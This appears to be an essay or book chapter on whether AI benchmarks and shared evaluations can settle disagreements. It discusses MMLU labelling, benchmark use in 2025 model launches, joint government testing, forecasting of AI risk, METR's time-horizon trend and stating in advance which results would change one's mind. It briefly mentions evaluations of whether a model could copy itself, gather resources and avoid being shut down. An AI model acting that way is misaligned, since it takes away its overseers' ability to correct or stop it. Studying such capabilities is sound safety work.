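The name given to a score can also hide a judgement about what the test measures. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported 90% for a capability called "general", compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's model. Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities*, notes that the figures came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. A reader could accept both figures without agreeing that MMLU measures general capability.

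Grill goes further and argues that capabilities are "contested constructions", which powerful companies try to make real by persuading people to believe in them. This is too strong for many results. Whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on what its developer calls the skill. But Grill is right that a test can't establish how important a skill is.

Release thresholds raise the same problem. A company that requires extra safeguards once a model scores 85% on a test chose that figure partly by deciding how much risk to accept, even though the rule looks like a technical specification. Two engineers who agree on how to run the test may still disagree about the threshold, and if they argue only about the test, they may never discuss the risk.

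### What companies cited in 2025

If shared tests give people common facts, developers should report many of the same tests and describe them in similar ways. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) checked this by recording every benchmark mentioned in the 2025 launch announcements of 11 major developers. The announcements covered 139 model releases, 112 of which cited at least one benchmark. The researchers then classified the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured and compared this with the developers' descriptions.

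One study found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) were each cited in only one release.

These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count a rarely used benchmark as heavily as a popular one. If ten developers each reported the same three tests plus five that no other developer used, 50 of the 53 benchmarks, or 94%, would be reported by only one developer each, yet any two developers' models would still have three tests in common.

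Even the most popular tests weren't universal. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases. If developers had chosen their tests independently, two releases picked at random would both have cited AIME 2025 22% of the time, and both would have cited MMMLU, the tenth most cited benchmark, 6% of the time. Close rivals probably choose more similar tests, since they want to be compared with each other, but many pairs of models must have had few or no published scores in common.

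Developers also gave the same test different meanings. LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark, tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A boundary object can mean different things to different groups, so this variation alone doesn't make the scores useless, and readers who know what LiveCodeBench contains can ignore the label.

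More seriously, the tests themselves weren't always the same. LiveCodeBench adds tasks over time, and some announcements didn't include the version used. Baack and colleagues had to work out the version from footnotes and the release date. Two scores labelled LiveCodeBench could therefore come from different sets of tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test, seems to have stayed in use despite criticism. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report. Since the report appeared shortly after midyear, this is weak evidence that mentions increased, but they did continue.

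Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in launch announcements work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". The evidence supports this for the announcements, but it doesn't show that the companies' engineers are confused, because the study left out technical reports and the documents in which developers usually discuss safety. A single person did the initial classification, although the others reviewed it. Together with the interviews, the study suggests that the kind of score that informs an expert can mislead a customer who doesn't know what the test leaves out.

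### Governments testing the same models

National AI institutes have tried to strengthen shared procedures by testing models together. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have run joint exercises since 2024. They tested two models' safeguards in ten languages in one exercise, and in another, in 2025, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best.

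A shared test plan is a good way to settle disputes about procedure. If two institutes follow the same plan and get different results, they can look for the cause in the translation, settings or scoring. For instance, a person and an AI judge may mark the same answer differently, and the institutes can compare the two marks. Once the institutes have fixed such differences, governments have less reason to dismiss each other's findings.

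Governments that agree on a test result would still face a political choice. Suppose institutes in two countries both find that a model gives dangerous help in 3% of attempts. One government might restrict the model and the other might allow it, because they expect different benefits or fear different harms. In a joint exercise, reporting the 3% separately from these decisions makes the disagreement easier to see, whereas a joint label such as "safe" would hide it.

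The EU's regulatory sandboxes make this second discussion part of the test. In a sandbox, a company develops or tries out an AI system under a regulator's supervision. Landa-Oregi and colleagues designed software to help companies, regulators and technical experts choose tests and interpret the results together. They point out that 99% accuracy at recognising objects may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a car that has to detect pedestrians. Their tool lets participants discuss such differences, but they leave a proper evaluation of its usefulness to later work.

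### Whether expected results would bring two camps closer

The Forecasting Research Institute studied a much harder disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people with opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, experts in relevant fields, gave a median probability of 20%. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. The groups discussed each other's arguments at length, but neither moved much towards the other.

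The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One candidate was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected even one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

An invented example helps explain why. A concerned person puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator will find these abilities. She would raise her estimate to 24% if the evaluator found them and lower it to 16% if not. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks there is a 5% chance that the evaluator will find them. He would raise his estimate to 1.05% if the evaluator did and lower it to 0.05% if not.

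The gap between the two people is now 19.9 points. If the evaluator doesn't find the abilities, the gap shrinks to about 16 points. If it finds them, the gap grows to about 23, even though both people responded reasonably and in the same direction. A shared result brings people's views closer only if one person's view changes much more than the other's, or in the opposite direction.

The study doesn't show that evaluations are useless for settling arguments, because it had few participants, they were guessing how they would react to future events, and the outcome they were asked about could be decades away. An evaluation could settle whether a particular model can copy itself but hardly change what people believe about the year 2100. The two groups were closer on a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a probability of 30% and the concerned group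 40%. So their disagreement was partly about how soon AI would do great harm and what kind of harm it would be.

### Three readings of the time-horizon trend

METR's finding that models can complete longer and longer tasks has led to a similar split. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats the trend as one of its main guides to when AI will automate AI research, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of that research. But Naam thinks OpenAI's internal data show slower growth in real work. Gary Marcus has objected that the chart measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which he considers a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

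AI Futures, Naam and Marcus could all accept that a certain model solved certain tasks. AI Futures and Naam disagree about whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to real research at about the same pace. Marcus rejects a premise behind that question, that the time a task takes people is a meaningful way to rank its difficulty for machines. If he is right, METR's chart shows no trend that could carry over to research or any other work.

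Running more models on METR's tasks wouldn't resolve either dispute. AI Futures would treat the results as another point on the curve, while Naam would still object that the tasks don't represent real work, and Marcus that the scale is wrong. To test Naam's objection, someone would have to compare the same models' performance on METR's tasks and on real projects. To test Marcus's, they could check whether human working time predicts a new model's failures better than other measures of difficulty do.

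METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations favours Naam's side, but designing evaluations is only one kind of research.

The scores in *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus helped to write, also allow opposite readings. The total rose from 27% in 2023 to 57% in 2025, so an optimist could calculate that gaining the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years at the same rate. A sceptic could reply that the whole gain came from seven of the ten abilities. The other three, which cover long-term memory and speed, hadn't improved and account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Both calculations are correct, and the total score can't settle whether the optimist or the sceptic is right about those three abilities starting to improve.

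### Stating beforehand what would change one's mind

Judging from these cases, a shared procedure settles a dispute if the parties state beforehand which result would change their minds, and then do change their minds when they get that result. Outsiders can check whether they did both without judging who was right about intelligence or risk.

The ImageNet study came fairly close to settling a disagreement. If years of repeated testing had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on fresh photographs. They didn't, so the researchers gave up that explanation.

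GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't meet this standard, because OpenAI and ARC Prize hadn't agreed on a harness beforehand. Even a perfect score in ARC Prize's own harness couldn't have settled whether Astra was AGI, though a poor score would have been evidence that it wasn't.

A statement made in advance also achieves little if whoever made it can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its promise of an automatic pause. Anyone who had relied on that promise to settle when the company would stop no longer had an answer.

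In their dispute over time horizons, AI Futures and Naam could choose 50 real research projects, each expected to take a skilled person a month, and hire judges who don't know which projects a model carried out. Each side would then write down how many successes it expected from a model with a given horizon, and how much a different result would change its view.

Suppose Naam gives a 10% chance to the claim that the trend carries over to real work, AI Futures gives it 90%, and both agree that a high number of successes is four times as likely if the claim is true. A high number should then raise Naam's estimate to about 31%. He would need three such results, each from a separate set of projects, to reach 88%. A low number that is four times as likely if the claim is false should lower AI Futures' estimate to about 69%. People who move only part of the way after one result may not be stubborn,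 and others can judge whether they are if the numbers are stated in advance.

People who use a benchmark to settle a disagreement should agree beforehand on who will audit its tasks and which faults would void the result. A sceptic who had promised to change his mind about coding models when one passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified could fairly have objected that some models had memorised answers. Without a prior agreement, the loser can always search for a flaw afterwards, and benchmarks have enough flaws that he will probably find one.

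Someone could also protect a view by saying they would give it up only for a result that will never happen. Publishing that condition exposes this, since others can ask why no likelier result would count. In some disputes, both sides may honestly answer that no score would change their minds, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. More testing won't help them, so they would do better to argue about the risk directly or hand the decision to someone with the authority to make it.
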